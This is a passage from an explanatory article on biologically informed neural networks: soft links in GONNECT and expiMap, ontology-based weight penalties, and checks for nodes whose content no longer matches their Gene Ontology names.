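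The Delft group has since revised the study. The first preprint, *GONNECT: A Gene Ontology-guided Neural Network for Explainable Cancer Typing*, presented soft links as a way to propose new biological interactions. The *GONNECT* software, which Verlaan, Lieftinck and colleagues released in August 2026, gives the paper's new title as "A critical evaluation of Gene Ontology priors in biologically-informed neural networks". The released materials include comparisons with two other autoencoders, OntoVAE and VEGA, and results from permuted data. The thesis's more optimistic claims about interpretation are therefore provisional.

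### Optional genes in expiMap

Soft links can also be limited to the gene lists that define each node. *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2023) does this in expiMap, an autoencoder for measurements of individual cells. Each of its compressed numbers stands for a gene programme, a set of genes that act together, such as a Reactome pathway. A single-layer linear decoder reconstructs each gene from the programmes that list it. A programme may also help to reconstruct a gene outside its list, but the absolute value of that weight is penalised. A further penalty switches off whole programmes that contribute nothing.

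To test the design, Lotfollahi and colleagues removed B cells, a type of immune cell, from the training data, together with the two programmes most specific to them. They then gave the model new data that contained B cells and added a node for one of the missing programmes. The trained node used 84 genes, 66 of them from the programme's list. Nine of the other 18 were B-cell markers, genes that are more active in B cells than in other cells. The researchers identified these markers from the same new data, so their presence shows that the node captured what distinguishes B cells in that data, but it is not independent evidence that the nine genes belong to the programme.

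In expiMap, the option to add genes is off by default. *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, which compares expiMap with other methods, notes that most of the demonstrations in the original expiMap paper used the default settings and so did not adapt the programmes to the data. To use optional genes, its own researchers raised the penalty in steps of 0.1 until more than 95% of the genes were inactive, and settled on 0.8. They used 0.4 for another task, recovering genes they had hidden from the lists.

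We learn less about a node from a list of its genes in the decoder than we would from a list in an encoder. The decoder's links show which genes a programme helps to reconstruct, but the programme's value comes from expiMap's unrestricted encoder, which can draw on any gene. Lieftinck made this point about earlier ontology-shaped autoencoders, all of which put the prior knowledge only in the decoder.

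### Pulling related terms together

An ontology can guide the weights without restricting any links. Che and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Computational Phenotyping*, predict patients' diagnoses with an ordinary network and add a penalty of the form

Σ Aₖₗ·‖βₖ − βₗ‖²,

summed over pairs of diagnoses. Here βₖ holds the weights from the last hidden layer to diagnosis k, and Aₖₗ measures how closely the ontology relates diagnoses k and l. If two closely related diagnoses (A = 1) have the weights (1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), the pair costs 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the cost falls to zero as the weights become equal. A rare diagnosis can thus borrow from a common relative, much as in GRAM.

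This penalty acts on differences between weights, so unlike Deep GONet's, it doesn't push any single link towards zero. The hidden nodes have no names that could mislead readers about what they represent, but they also don't explain a prediction in medical terms.

### When a node keeps its name but changes its content

Soft links remove the strict mask's guarantee about which genes can reach a node, and the network's diagram doesn't show this. This risk adds to the one in *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, where nodes failed to recover the right values even though every link was correct.

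Researchers can look for diverted nodes by computing the documented share of each node's incoming weight:

documented share = Σ|documented weights| / Σ|all weights|.

For the chemokine node in Deep GONet, the share is at most about 1.5%. A threshold on individual weights wouldn't flag this node, because each undocumented link into it is weaker than either documented one. The share is only a rough guide, since many weak inputs may cancel out. It also covers only one layer, so a node that relies only on documented links may still receive its signal from a diverted node below. A more direct check is to set all the undocumented links in the network to zero and compare each node's values before and after, patient by patient. If a node's values change completely, explanations shouldn't refer to it by its ontology term.

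Another remedy is to add unnamed nodes for information that doesn't fit the ontology. Bourgeais and colleagues planned to add such nodes for genes without annotations. expiMap adds them when a trained model receives new data. The existing weights stay fixed, so the new data can't change what the named nodes respond to, and a penalty on statistical dependence discourages the new nodes from duplicating the old ones.

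Lotfollahi and colleagues tested these nodes by also withholding the programmes for the response to interferon, a protein that cells release during infections. They gave the model three unnamed nodes and new data that included cells treated with interferon. One node separated treated from untreated cells, another distinguished myeloid cells (a family of immune cells that includes monocytes), and the third captured a weaker signal from dendritic cells. To work out what the first two nodes represented, the researchers compared the nodes' 50 most influential genes with known programmes and with the genes that differed between groups of cells.
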